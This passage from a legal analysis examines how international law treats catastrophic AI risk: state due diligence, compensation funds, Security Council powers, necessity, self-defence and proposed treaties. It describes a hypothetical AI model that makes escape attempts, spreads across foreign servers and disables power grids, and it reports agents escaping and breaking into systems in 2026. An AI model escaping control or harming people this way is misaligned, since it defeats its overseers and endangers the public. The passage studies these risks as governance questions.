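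A is expected to take the care that "a good Government" would, and more care is expected when the danger or the state's resources are greater. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, lists similar factors for protecting the environment beyond national borders, including available technology and international standards. A has no rules on risk assessment or incident reports, and the fact that the EU and California do would also count against it.

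A might reply that its laws gave officials no power over the company. Britain made a similar argument in the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard had built the Confederacy a warship that captured or destroyed more than 60 American merchant vessels. Britain argued that it owed only the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns. The tribunal objected that this overlooked a neutral state's duty to amend inadequate laws, and Britain had to pay $15.5 million. By contrast, after a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry adequately.

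Under the articles, A should have required the company to get permission before starting, and should have based its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. The company could carry out the assessment, but A would be expected to appoint an authority to evaluate it and to accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. Luo (2026), who writes about hostile AI operations that fall short of armed force, suggests compute governance as a practical tool, which controls access to the computing power that AI needs. A might, for instance, require data centres to verify their customers and report very large training runs.

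If the assessment had shown a risk of significant harm, A should have notified B and C, sent them the technical information behind it and waited up to six months for their response. B and C could have demanded consultations but not vetoed the project. These rules suit a chemical plant near a border better than an AI model. Almost every state might be "likely to be affected" by a model that can spread over the internet, and six months is a long time in AI development. A could also withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets. A general warning to all states, with a summary of the safety findings, would be a more realistic expectation.

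B and C would not have to prove that the company acted on A's behalf. As the ICJ explained in 2025, a state that fails to regulate private companies with due diligence is responsible for its own failure. B and C could also establish that A broke the law without proving that its failure caused the deaths, but they would have to prove causation to get compensation.

International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual causation, whether the harm would have happened without the conduct, from legal causation, whether the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. The International Court of Justice requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus". A state accused of failing to regulate an AI laboratory would argue that the model might have escaped even if the laboratory had been licensed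 and inspected, and such an argument can succeed. In 2007 the court found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it awarded Bosnia no compensation because the evidence did not show that Serbia could have averted the killing.

B and C could answer that any competent inspector would have halted the tests after the second escape attempt, but they would need the company's records to prove it. If old and badly protected software in B's power grid contributed to the damage, A would still have to pay, because the court has held that a state isn't exempt just because there were other causes. The amount A owes might be reduced, however.

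If a criminal in state D had directed the attack, D's failures would become relevant and A's link to the deaths would be weaker. According to an article in Just Security, an American online law journal, a state "arguably" owes due diligence when it allows companies to develop AI agents on its territory, and this duty covers misuse as well as malfunction. In either version, B and C would also need a court with jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so if A were one of them, B and C would probably have to rely on diplomacy, sanctions or other lawful countermeasures.

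### Why compensation comes too late

A state that breaks international law must make full reparation, which means restoring the previous situation or, where that is impossible, paying for the loss. The International Law Commission preferred prevention because compensation often can't restore what an accident destroyed. If humanity went extinct, no one would be left to order, pay or receive compensation.

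Compensation also becomes less useful as the death toll rises. In 2022 the ICJ ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million over a war, including $225 million for harm to people. The court estimated that Uganda owed reparation for 10,000 to 15,000 deaths. Even if the whole $225 million had been for deaths, it would have come to only $15,000 to $22,500 per death.

At those rates, A would owe between $750 million and $1.1 billion for the 50,000 deaths in the example, which a rich state could pay. For 830 million deaths, or 10% of humanity, it would owe between $12 trillion and $19 trillion, roughly 40% to 60% of annual US output. A catastrophe on that scale would probably have ruined A as well. The threat of liability therefore deters less when the danger is greatest. Once the possible damage exceeds everything a company or state owns, a catastrophe ten times worse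 would not increase what it could lose in court.

For the largest risks, then, the duty is useful only if other states can enforce it before anyone dies. Case law helps them to some extent. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica should have assessed the effects of a road it was building beside a river on the border with Nicaragua, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. By the same reasoning, a state could complain that another had never assessed its most dangerous AI models, without waiting for one to escape.

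States that had suffered no harm might be able to complain too. In 2025 the ICJ held that duties to protect the climate are owed to all states, because all have an interest in shared resources such as the atmosphere. A state that hasn't been harmed can therefore demand that a violation stop, though it can't claim compensation for itself. Every state surely has at least as great an interest in the survival of humanity, but no court has yet applied this reasoning to AI.

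### Liability and compensation across borders

Compensation can still work for smaller disasters, so some writers want to make it quicker and more certain. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, proposed a model law in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. The law would make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning that victims would not have to prove carelessness. That is one of the hardest parts of a claim, because outsiders rarely know what precautions a company took.

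The group argues that a single failure could cause more damage than any victim or insurer could absorb. If so, the developer probably couldn't pay for all of it either, and strict liability would work mainly as a deterrent. The proposal is also for national law, so victims in B and C in the example would benefit only if A adopted it and A's courts accepted claims from abroad, or if their own courts could enforce a judgment against the company.

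Tran looks to older industries, above all nuclear power, for possible models of international compensation. In the 1950s American companies hesitated to build reactors because an accident could bankrupt them and insurers would not cover the full risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a government guarantee. European states later agreed on a similar system in the Paris Convention, which also directs all claims to the reactor's operator. This rule, which lawyers call channelling, means victims don't have to work out whether the operator, the builder or a supplier was to blame.

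The treaties on oil spills from tankers are another model. The shipowner is liable first, and a fund financed by companies that receive oil by sea pays much of the rest. An AI fund could work the same way, with a levy on developers or on large purchases of computing power.

| Regime | Who pays first | Who pays next | Money for one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act (1957) | Reactor operator's insurer | US government | About $560 million at first |
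| Paris Convention on nuclear accidents, as amended | Reactor operator, at least €700 million | Operator's state, €500 million; all parties together, €300 million | €1.5 billion |
| Oil spill treaties | Shipowner | Companies that receive oil by sea | Up to about $1 billion |
| Space Liability Convention (1972) | State that launched the object | Nobody | No fixed limit |

The Paris Convention's €1.5 billion would provide €30,000 for each of the 50,000 deaths in the example. If 830 million people died, it would provide €1.81 per death. A pooled fund is therefore a reasonable way to compensate for a serious AI accident, but it would provide almost no compensation for a global catastrophe.

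Under the Space Liability Convention, a state is liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground even if it took every possible care. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. A similar rule for AI would let harmed states claim compensation without arguing about due diligence. But states accepted the space rule when only governments launched satellites, and the leading AI powers have little reason to accept the same liability for the conduct of private companies.

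Tran sees several obstacles to copying the nuclear system. States would have to define an "AI incident" and decide who is liable for one. A reactor has one operator, but a model may pass through a developer, a company that adapts it and thousands of users. A small company in a poor country could not insure itself against a disaster, and a fund backed by governments might make taxpayers cover the losses while AI companies keep the profits. Rivalry between the United States and China makes agreement harder. Tran doesn't propose a specific institution.

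The International Law Commission drew up principles in 2006 on compensating victims of cross-border harm. Under these principles, operators should compensate victims promptly, without proof of fault, backed by insurance and industry funds. But the principles are not binding, and they have the same scope as the 2001 articles, including the limit to physical consequences.

### Whether the general rules are clear enough

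Some lawyers think a new AI regime may be unnecessary. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* argues that international law is technology-neutral and already applies to AI, just as the law on the use of force applies to every kind of weapon. On this view, general rules are an advantage because they can adapt to inventions nobody foresaw, whereas a treaty could take years, fall behind the technology and weaken existing standards in the search for consensus.

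A regulator in state A might find the standard of "all appropriate measures" unhelpful because it doesn't specify which models need a licence, how many escape attempts in testing are too many, or whether inspectors may trust the company's own results. The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a general topic in 2025, and its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, acknowledged a lack of clarity in a first report in April 2026, according to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*.

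Courts have made the standard somewhat more concrete. Foster finds seven elements of due diligence in the climate opinion:

- appropriate laws, administration and enforcement;
- the active pursuit of scientific information;
- relevant international rules and standards;
- the state's own capabilities;
- precaution where the science is uncertain;
- assessment of the risks;
- notification of other states and consultation with them.

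An official could use this list to plan a regulator's work. State A had done none of the seven things on it, so it would fail to meet the duty under any interpretation. The list is much less useful for deciding whether a government that has done all seven has done enough.

For the climate, treaty targets and scientific reports fill most of that gap. The ICJ suggested that a state that fully complies with the climate treaties also substantially meets its customary duties. Foster notes that a state outside those treaties may have to prove that its policies are adequate if it doesn't cooperate in an equivalent way.

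AI still has no equivalent targets. Non-binding standards can help define due diligence, so a court could look to the EU's code of practice or the UN panel's reports. But if State A licensed its developers and tested whether the model could escape, while State B thought A should have banned the model altogether, existing law would give a judge very little basis for choosing between them.

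## Could an AI threat justify Security Council action or the use of force?

The UN Security Council could lawfully treat a dangerous AI system as a threat to the peace and order states to act against it, but any of its five permanent members could veto the decision. A state acting alone could lawfully do much less. The plea of necessity might excuse some steps that would otherwise be illegal if they were taken to contain a system that had already escaped. Unsafe training abroad is not an armed attack, so it would not justify bombing a data centre.

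### What the Council can order

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council decides whether a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. If it finds one, it can call for provisional measures to stop the situation getting worse (Article 40), impose sanctions (Article 41) or authorise military force (Article 42). UN member states must carry out its binding decisions, which need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto.

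The Council could use these powers to order a state to suspend a training run, or to ban the sale of AI chips to a reckless developer. It could also order every country to cut a data centre off from the internet, because Article 41 allows it to call for the interruption of "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication".

The Charter never defines a threat to the peace. The National (2026) explains that the drafters were thinking of one state attacking another, but that the Council later extended the idea to civil wars. In 1992 its members declared that instability with economic, social, humanitarian or ecological causes could also threaten peace. The term still has almost no definition, but the Council has the authority to apply it, and doing so has powerful legal consequences. "Global catastrophic risk" has a definition but no comparable authority or consequence in international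 law. The Council can act on a threat to the peace before anyone dies, and the threat need not meet a minimum death toll or probability.

### Ebola, COVID-19 and climate change

The Council has dealt with several dangers that were not wars.

| Danger | Vote | Wording | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction, 2004 | 15–0 | Threat to peace and security | All states must pass laws against private possession |
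| Ebola, 2014 | 15–0 | Threat to peace and security | Appeals for aid and an end to travel bans |
| COVID-19, 2020 | 15–0 | "Likely to endanger" peace and security | Demand for ceasefires |
| Climate change, 2021 | 12–2, Russian veto | Risk to peace and security (draft) | None |

When the Council acted on Ebola in September 2014, the outbreak had killed about 2,600 people, far below any researcher's threshold for a global catastrophe. Members feared the outbreak would undo Liberia's and Sierra Leone's recovery from civil war. The affected countries wanted help, and about 130 states co-sponsored the resolution. The Council mostly made requests and did not expressly invoke its enforcement powers.

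The climate resolution that Ireland and Niger proposed in December 2021 was also modest. It would have made climate-related security risks part of the UN's work on preventing conflict, without requiring anyone to cut emissions. Russia vetoed it, India voted against it and China abstained. Russia and India argued that climate change belonged in the UN's climate negotiations.

An AI disaster could be sudden and urgent, like Ebola, but the politics would be closer to those of climate change, because restrictions would fall on the United States and China. Even a sudden emergency might not produce quick agreement. Disagreement between the United States and China about mentioning the World Health Organization helped delay the Council's resolution on COVID-19 until July 2020, by which time about 500,000 people had died.

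The 2004 resolution is the most useful precedent for AI misuse. It requires every state to prohibit private groups from making or acquiring biological weapons. States must also control related materials, including technology on national control lists that could help someone design such a weapon. If a state put certain AI models on its list, the resolution would arguably require it to control them. The Council could make that duty explicit without deciding whether AI might cause extinction.

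### The Council's debates on AI

Britain convened the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, where Secretary-General António Guterres urged members to "exercise leadership on AI", as the United Nations reported. The United States convened a second formal meeting in December 2024, and Guterres told ministers there that every delay in setting international guardrails increased the risk for everyone (UN Geneva, 2024).

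Members could not agree on what the Council should do about AI. According to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, some wanted it to anticipate new threats, while others preferred to leave AI to the General Assembly and specialised forums. In a joint statement in December 2025, four members promised to keep following AI's implications for the Council's mandate, but Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* points out that they avoided taking a position on how to govern AI.

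Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that on 23 September 2026 the Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio told members the dangers were "real and imminent". Dario Amodei said badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

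Liberia's ambassador argued that any technology affecting warfare, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council". The United States rejected international controls (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). Russia's representative supported human control of AI but wanted each state to decide on its own controls (Shang and Tan, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). Because both countries hold vetoes, a binding resolution on AI development had no realistic chance of passing that month.

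The Council has not found that AI is a threat to the peace. *Aware but Unwired*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, calls AI's implications for such findings "underdeveloped" and reports no consensus among the permanent members for a dedicated AI body. An informal expert group on technology, peace and security later met for the first time on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

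### What other UN organs could do

Reinmar Nindler's 2019 article on the UN's capability to manage existential risks is one of the few legal studies to focus on AI. Rhodes and Kemp found only a handful of studies on whether international law or the UN could handle such risks, and thought their overview of governance was rather cursory. The UN's capability depends heavily on which organ acts.

Only the Security Council could impose binding measures on every member state within days. The General Assembly can investigate, make recommendations and create bodies such as the scientific panel. Under a 1950 resolution, it can also recommend collective measures when a veto blocks the Council, but it cannot order a state to stop a training run. The Secretary-General can bring a danger to the Council's attention under Article 99 of the Charter, but when Guterres did so over Gaza in December 2023, the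 United States vetoed a ceasefire resolution two days later. The ICJ can give an advisory opinion, but its climate opinion took more than two years.

### Necessity

A state that cannot get the Council to act might rely on necessity, a plea that excuses a breach of international law in an emergency. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state cannot use the plea if it contributed to the danger.

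In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, just outside British waters, and began leaking oil. When salvage failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil, and no government protested. The International Law Commission cites this as a case in which a plea of necessity could have succeeded. The danger was visible, Britain had tried other methods, and the owner had already abandoned the ship.

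Hungary failed to meet the test in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). It had stopped work on a dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia because it feared for the Danube's ecology and Budapest's drinking water. The ICJ accepted that these were essential interests but found the dangers too uncertain. It added that a distant peril can still be "imminent" if it is already "certain and inevitable".

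That reading of "imminent" covers dangers that are slow to arrive, but it doesn't help when the danger itself is in doubt. Extinction by AI is grave enough for any test, but nobody can show that a particular training run would make it inevitable. Bengio was giving a scientist's warning when he called the dangers imminent, whereas a court would want evidence about a particular system. The Commission still allows some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

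A plea of necessity is more likely to succeed once a system has escaped. In the earlier example, a model trained in state A spread to rented servers in several countries and shut down power grids in state B. Suppose B hacked into those servers to delete the remaining copies. Germany and the Netherlands accept that necessity can apply to cyber operations, and B could point to a danger that had already killed people. But B would first have to ask the host countries for help if there was time, and it could not wipe a server that a foreign hospital's patients depended on.

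Necessity cannot excuse aggression, so it would not allow B to bomb A's data centre. A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the danger. This could exclude the states most likely to invoke the plea, since a government that had raced to build similar systems might have helped create the emergency.

State A might instead plead *force majeure*, which excuses a state when events beyond its control make it impossible to comply with the law. Albader (2023) discusses this plea in relation to malfunctioning weapons. The plea is unavailable if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if it accepted the risk. A would probably fail because it let the company carry on after two escape attempts.

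### Self-defence

The Charter bans the use of force between states, except when the Security Council authorises it or a state acts in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In 1986 the ICJ held that the scale and effects of an operation determine whether it is an armed attack. International Law Blog notes that Australia, Estonia, France and the United States also assess cyber operations mainly by their consequences. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody and destroyed nothing comparable to a military target, so it would fall far short of an armed attack, even though investigators counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days.

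Training an unsafe model is not an armed attack, even if it is reckless. Some states accept that they may strike first when an attack is imminent. The traditional standard comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States to destroy a steamboat supplying rebels in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that might produce a dangerous system months later does not meet that standard. If state A's army were about to use the finished model to attack state B, B would have a much better argument for striking first, because it would face an imminent attack by a state.

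The Council applied this distinction to a dangerous technology in 1981, after Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak nuclear reactor. Israel argued that Iraq would use the reactor to build weapons to attack Israel. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter.

*Article XII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty against superintelligence argues that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". It would allow parties to sabotage AI projects, seize chips or destroy hardware, even in countries that had not joined the treaty. Such action would have to be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. These limits are sensible, but a treaty cannot take away the UN Charter rights of a state that never agreed to it.

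The precedents in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) are also weak. The paper relies on the Security Council's enforcement powers, which individual states do not have, and cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Naderi (2025) argues that pre-emptive force is unlawful without an actual armed attack, and that mostly Western scholars and military manuals have made a contested doctrine look like emerging custom by citing one another. This position is stricter than the *Caroline* standard, but unsafe AI training would not justify force under either.

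A system already out of control is a harder case. If it killed 40,000 people by disabling power grids, the scale and effects would match those of a major armed attack. But A did not order the attack, and a runaway model is neither a state nor an armed group. Some governments, including the United States, claim a right to use force against armed groups in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. Other states dispute this, and the ICJ has never endorsed it. Terranova (2023), who examines how the doctrine applies to AI, suggests removing "unable" from the test. Otherwise, B might claim a right to bomb a country that merely lacked the engineers to find a hidden copy of the system.

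Force in self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Once copies of the AI were running in several countries, bombing the original data centre would not stop them, so it would be hard to justify as necessary. A strike before the AI escaped might have worked, but there would have been no attack yet to defend against.

### When a state's survival is at stake

The ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons is the closest international law comes to a separate rule for existential threats. The court found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether it would in an extreme case of self-defence "in which the very survival of a State would be at stake". The judges split seven to seven on these findings, and the president cast the deciding vote.

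The court's opinion does not support a preventive strike on an AI laboratory, although a government could argue that if survival might justify even nuclear weapons, it must justify a conventional strike on a data centre. The court left open which weapons a state may use when it already has a right to self-defence, not whether a threat to survival creates that right. The judges held unanimously that any use of nuclear weapons must meet all the requirements of Article 51, including an armed attack.

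It also concerned the survival of a state, which can conflict with the survival of humanity. The court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, warned in a separate declaration against putting a state's survival above that of mankind. A strike on an American or Chinese data centre might prevent an existential danger from AI but start a nuclear war.

### Whether the label could license preventive war

If "existential risk" became a ground for using force, governments could easily abuse it. The researchers' definitions set no minimum probability, so a state could describe almost any rival's frontier laboratory as an existential threat. The accusing state might keep its evidence secret, and its real aim might be commercial or military advantage. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist, and outsiders would find it even harder to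 check a model's dangerous abilities than to check for such weapons.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and that this prospect deters such bids. Their argument is about strategy and does not make the strikes legal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but gives reasons to doubt that they would do so over superintelligence.

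Data centres are vulnerable to military attack. In March 2026 Iranian drones reportedly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain (Moffet and Travers, 2026, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*). A legal excuse for such strikes would remove one of the few remaining restraints on them. That legal restraint may already be weakening, since the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* accuses the US administration of no longer even pretending to comply with the law on force.

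Supporters of collective action can reply that the label need not give any state a right to act alone. If only the Security Council could authorise force, the accuser would have to persuade at least eight other members and avoid a veto. Permanent members with competing interests would be unlikely to approve a war that served only one of them.

This safeguard is better at preventing a bad war than at stopping a dangerous project. The United States and China, the leading AI powers, could each veto enforcement measures against themselves, because the Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain only on some resolutions about peaceful settlement. The Council could therefore halt a reckless project in a smaller country while doing nothing about a more dangerous one in California or Beijing.

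States can also go further than the Council intended when it authorised force. In 2011 the Council allowed force to protect civilians in Libya, and the NATO campaign that followed helped to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Russia and China accused NATO of exceeding its mandate. A resolution on AI would need to name the target facility, limit the permitted force and set an expiry date, so that states could not use the danger from one data centre to justify a longer war.

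## What international regulation would follow from the classification?

Classifying AI as a global catastrophic or existential risk would still leave states to negotiate the rules. Writers who accept the classification have proposed very different arrangements, from a global regulator with authority over laboratories everywhere to a small agency that oversees a few prohibitions. Most of the measures they propose would also make sense for much smaller disasters. These writers need the classification mainly to justify acting without any estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and stopping a line of research altogether.

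### Wilson's treaty on emerging technologies

Wilson wants a single binding treaty to cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. The three technologies may merge, for instance if an AI system designs an organism, and states could add later dangers to the treaty without negotiating from scratch. Every state would need to join, because researchers could otherwise move to a country without rules, as the American physicist Richard Seed threatened to do in the 1990s if the United States banned human cloning.

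The treaty would rest on a strong form of precaution. Wilson thinks it would be too weak if it only barred states from using uncertainty as an excuse for delay, or only allowed exceptions to trade rules. A better model is the convention on trade in endangered species (CITES), whose parties must act in the best interest of a species if the science is uncertain. Once experts found "reasonable grounds for concern" that a technology's risk exceeded an acceptable level, states would have to restrict or prohibit it, and its developers might have to rebut the concern before they could continue.

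For some dangers, no amount of research will produce a probability. For these, Wilson borrows from Sunstein and suggests that experts work out how to prevent an extremely bad worst case, however unlikely, and that states take those steps if the cost is modest. One such step would be to require an approved failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons. Nobody yet knows how to build a failsafe that such a system could not get around, so the requirement might amount to a ban on these systems rather than a modest cost.

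The expert body would have regulatory authority in every member state, much as the Environmental Protection Agency has in the United States. Its scientists, lawyers, officials and civil society representatives could require permits, set laboratory rules, ban a technology and punish violators even if nobody was harmed. States could overrule it by a simple or two-thirds majority, and a similar vote could amend the treaty for all members. If 190 states joined, overruling the experts would take 96 or 127 votes, so the United States and China together could not overrule them without other states' votes.

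Wilson's model for binding majority votes is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. But under its original text, a two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave the largest users more weight. A similar rule for AI, based on computing power, would give the United States a veto, since it has most of the computing capacity in the largest known AI clusters.

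Wilson also doubts that ordinary courts could review such decisions. Many American federal courts ask whether a scientific claim is testable and generally accepted, and nobody can test a claim about the end of humanity. States would therefore either set up "science courts", whose scientifically literate judges would have to consider minority opinions, or create an international court open to individual citizens. For some activities, the developer would have to prove that they posed no unacceptable risk.

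The public would help decide what risk is acceptable. The experts would invite comments before major decisions unless they were urgent, and civil society groups could attend treaty meetings as observers. Members and companies would have to report on their work, and the public would receive annual safety reports.

Under Wilson's proposal, scientists would have to complete training and follow a code of conduct. They would also have to report colleagues who broke the code, as American lawyers must. Laboratories above a set level of danger would register internationally, announce regulated work in advance and open their records to inspectors. Unsafe laboratories would pay substantial fines, and governments would pay for significant damage caused by poor supervision. States would even limit the number of high-danger laboratories to what their regulators could oversee.

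Under the last part of the treaty, a subsidiary body could make scientists remove dangerous details from a paper but not suppress it entirely. Wilson had in mind two studies of engineered H5N1 bird flu. An American advisory board at first wanted to keep parts of them secret, but it changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both appeared that year. Redaction would help less with AI, because removing a few of a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would not make the rest safe to publish.

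### Llerena's risk tiers

*Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023) proposes a regime specifically for AI's existential risks. It is difficult to define which systems such a regime should cover. A 2022 draft of the EU AI Act defined general-purpose AI so broadly that it would have included GPT-3, an early language model that Llerena says definitely poses no existential threat. Llerena would therefore follow the UN drug treaties, which place each substance in a schedule with its own restrictions. AI models would likewise be sorted into tiers based on how developers built them, what people use them for and what they can do. At first the tiers would rely largely on the chips, computing power and time used to train a model, because people are poor judges of what a model can do.

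A new Global Organization for High-Risk Artificial Intelligence would manage the tiers. If a model seemed to be in the wrong one, the process would run as follows:

1. A member state or one of the organisation's expert bodies alerts the secretariat.
2. The secretariat decides who needs to know. It would not publicise a model that could design a biological weapon.
3. Independent experts, in a body modelled on the World Health Organization, assess the model, and their scientific findings are final. In the meantime a commission of states can assign a provisional tier, whose safety rules bind every member.
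4. The commission decides on the tier, and its decision becomes permanent after a short period, such as 90 days.
5. A state that disagrees can appeal to the UN's Economic and Social Council, which can confirm, change or reverse the decision.

The UN's drug commission has 53 members, and some of its listing decisions need a two-thirds majority. If the AI commission had the same size and voting rule, 36 votes would be enough to set a model's tier, and no state would have a veto.

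Each member would set up a scientific authority to judge a model's dangers and a management authority to issue licences, as members of CITES do for trade in endangered species. Members could outlaw high-risk models by default, so that a developer would need a licence to train or release one and might have to prove it was safe. Outside testers would look for dangerous behaviour before release. In a survey that Llerena cites, 98% of the experts who responded supported such testing for powerful models.

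Llerena's second objective is accountability. Members would publish annual reports, keep records of advanced chips and data centres, and control trade in the chips. They would also require companies to report misuse, and would punish serious violations under national law. A member that broke the treaty could face arbitration, a case before the International Court of Justice or suspension of its rights, and other members could complain to the Security Council.

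Some evidence supports this emphasis on enforcement. Steven Hoffman and colleagues analysed 82 studies in 2022 and found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. The exceptions were trade and finance treaties and those with enforcement mechanisms. Reporting, oversight and complaint procedures did not show a similar benefit, but Llerena sensibly keeps them because regulators can't punish breaches they don't know about. The finding about trade treaties may also point to a weakness in the plan, since suspension penalises a country only if it values the benefits of membership.

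The comparison with drugs is limited because a drug is a fixed molecule, whereas users can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after release, which may give it abilities that nobody assessed. Controls based on computing power would also miss small specialised systems. Llerena describes how researchers at a pharmaceutical company took a model built to avoid toxic molecules and reversed it to seek them. It proposed molecules that appeared more toxic than known chemical warfare agents. Llerena accepts that hardware controls would need separate records of such models.

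### Chesterman's agency

The history of nuclear regulation suggests that a smaller institution has better prospects. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed an international body with exclusive control of atomic power, from raw materials to power plants, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Wilson's regulator looks more like that plan than like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was created in 1957 with a more limited role. States gained access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for promising not to use it for weapons. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, proposes an AI agency modelled on the IAEA and calls comprehensive global regulation "unrealistic and probably undesirable".

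Chesterman's agency would uphold a few red lines. States would agree not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, or AI with a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable. They would also prevent anyone from deploying a system that officials could not trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. The agency would set safety standards, share information about rogue systems and receive emergency warnings. A board of selected member states would oversee the agency. Governments would enforce the rules at home, with the Security Council as the last resort.

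Such an agency need not be large. When Chesterman wrote, the IAEA had about 2,500 staff and a budget of $700 million, making it less than a quarter the size of Tokyo's fire department. He saw no immediate danger of an uncontrollable AI at the time, and expected states to accept the principle of control first and then review periodically whether research needed limits. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 is a good reason to hold the first review soon.

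Checking compliance would be harder than in the nuclear case. IAEA inspectors track physical material that a state uses either for peaceful purposes or for a bomb. A finished AI model is only software, as Llerena notes, and a company that tries to build a safe one may later discover that it is dangerous. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. For example, an auditor could check whether a company had run the required tests and stopped when a model failed them, without having to predict everything the model might do.

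| Proposal | What triggers a duty | Who decides | How compliance is checked | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Reasonable grounds for concern, or an extremely bad worst case | Expert body, which states can overrule by vote | Registration, inspection, reports | Fines and injunctions; states pay for some damage |
| Llerena | A model's or chip's place in a risk tier | Commission of states, on expert advice | Licences, chip records, trade permits, reports | Court cases, suspension, complaints to the Security Council; national penalties |
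| Chesterman | A real risk that a system is uncontrollable, or a system nobody can trace | Member states, through a board | National regulators; information shared through the agency | National enforcement; Security Council in extreme cases |

### Newer proposals

Warnings from AI companies led to further calls for regulation in 2026. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that those warnings require urgent international legal efforts. Koh is a former chief lawyer of the US State Department. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Robinson is a former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief, and Üzümcü ran the organisation that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention.

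The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a stronger model than nuclear inspections do. Any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, which cannot veto it. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty organisation's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. A similar power over data centres would make it risky to hide a training run. But no state demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, probably in part because a wrong accusation would be embarrassing.

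In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. An action plan published at the same time combines help for developing countries with risk assessment, controls that vary with the level of risk, and emergency response. The plan partly resembles the bargain Chesterman recommends, access to technology in return for cooperation, but it only states aims and sets no penalties.

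On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Governments have yet to negotiate what would trigger a duty, who would carry out the checks or what would happen to a state that broke its commitments. G20 agreements are normally political commitments, so the compact would probably be soft law unless states later turned it into a treaty.

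### Which measures need the label

Smaller harms would justify most of these measures. The EU and California already require risk assessments and incident reports to guard against far smaller disasters. A rule that officials must be able to trace an AI system to its owner would be worth having just to combat fraud.

A treaty can gain worldwide membership without a threat to humanity's existence. States agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals because emissions from any country damaged a layer that protects everyone, and nobody had to show that the damage would kill a tenth of the world's population. An AI system that can copy itself across borders raises the same problem, whether it threatens thousands of people or billions.

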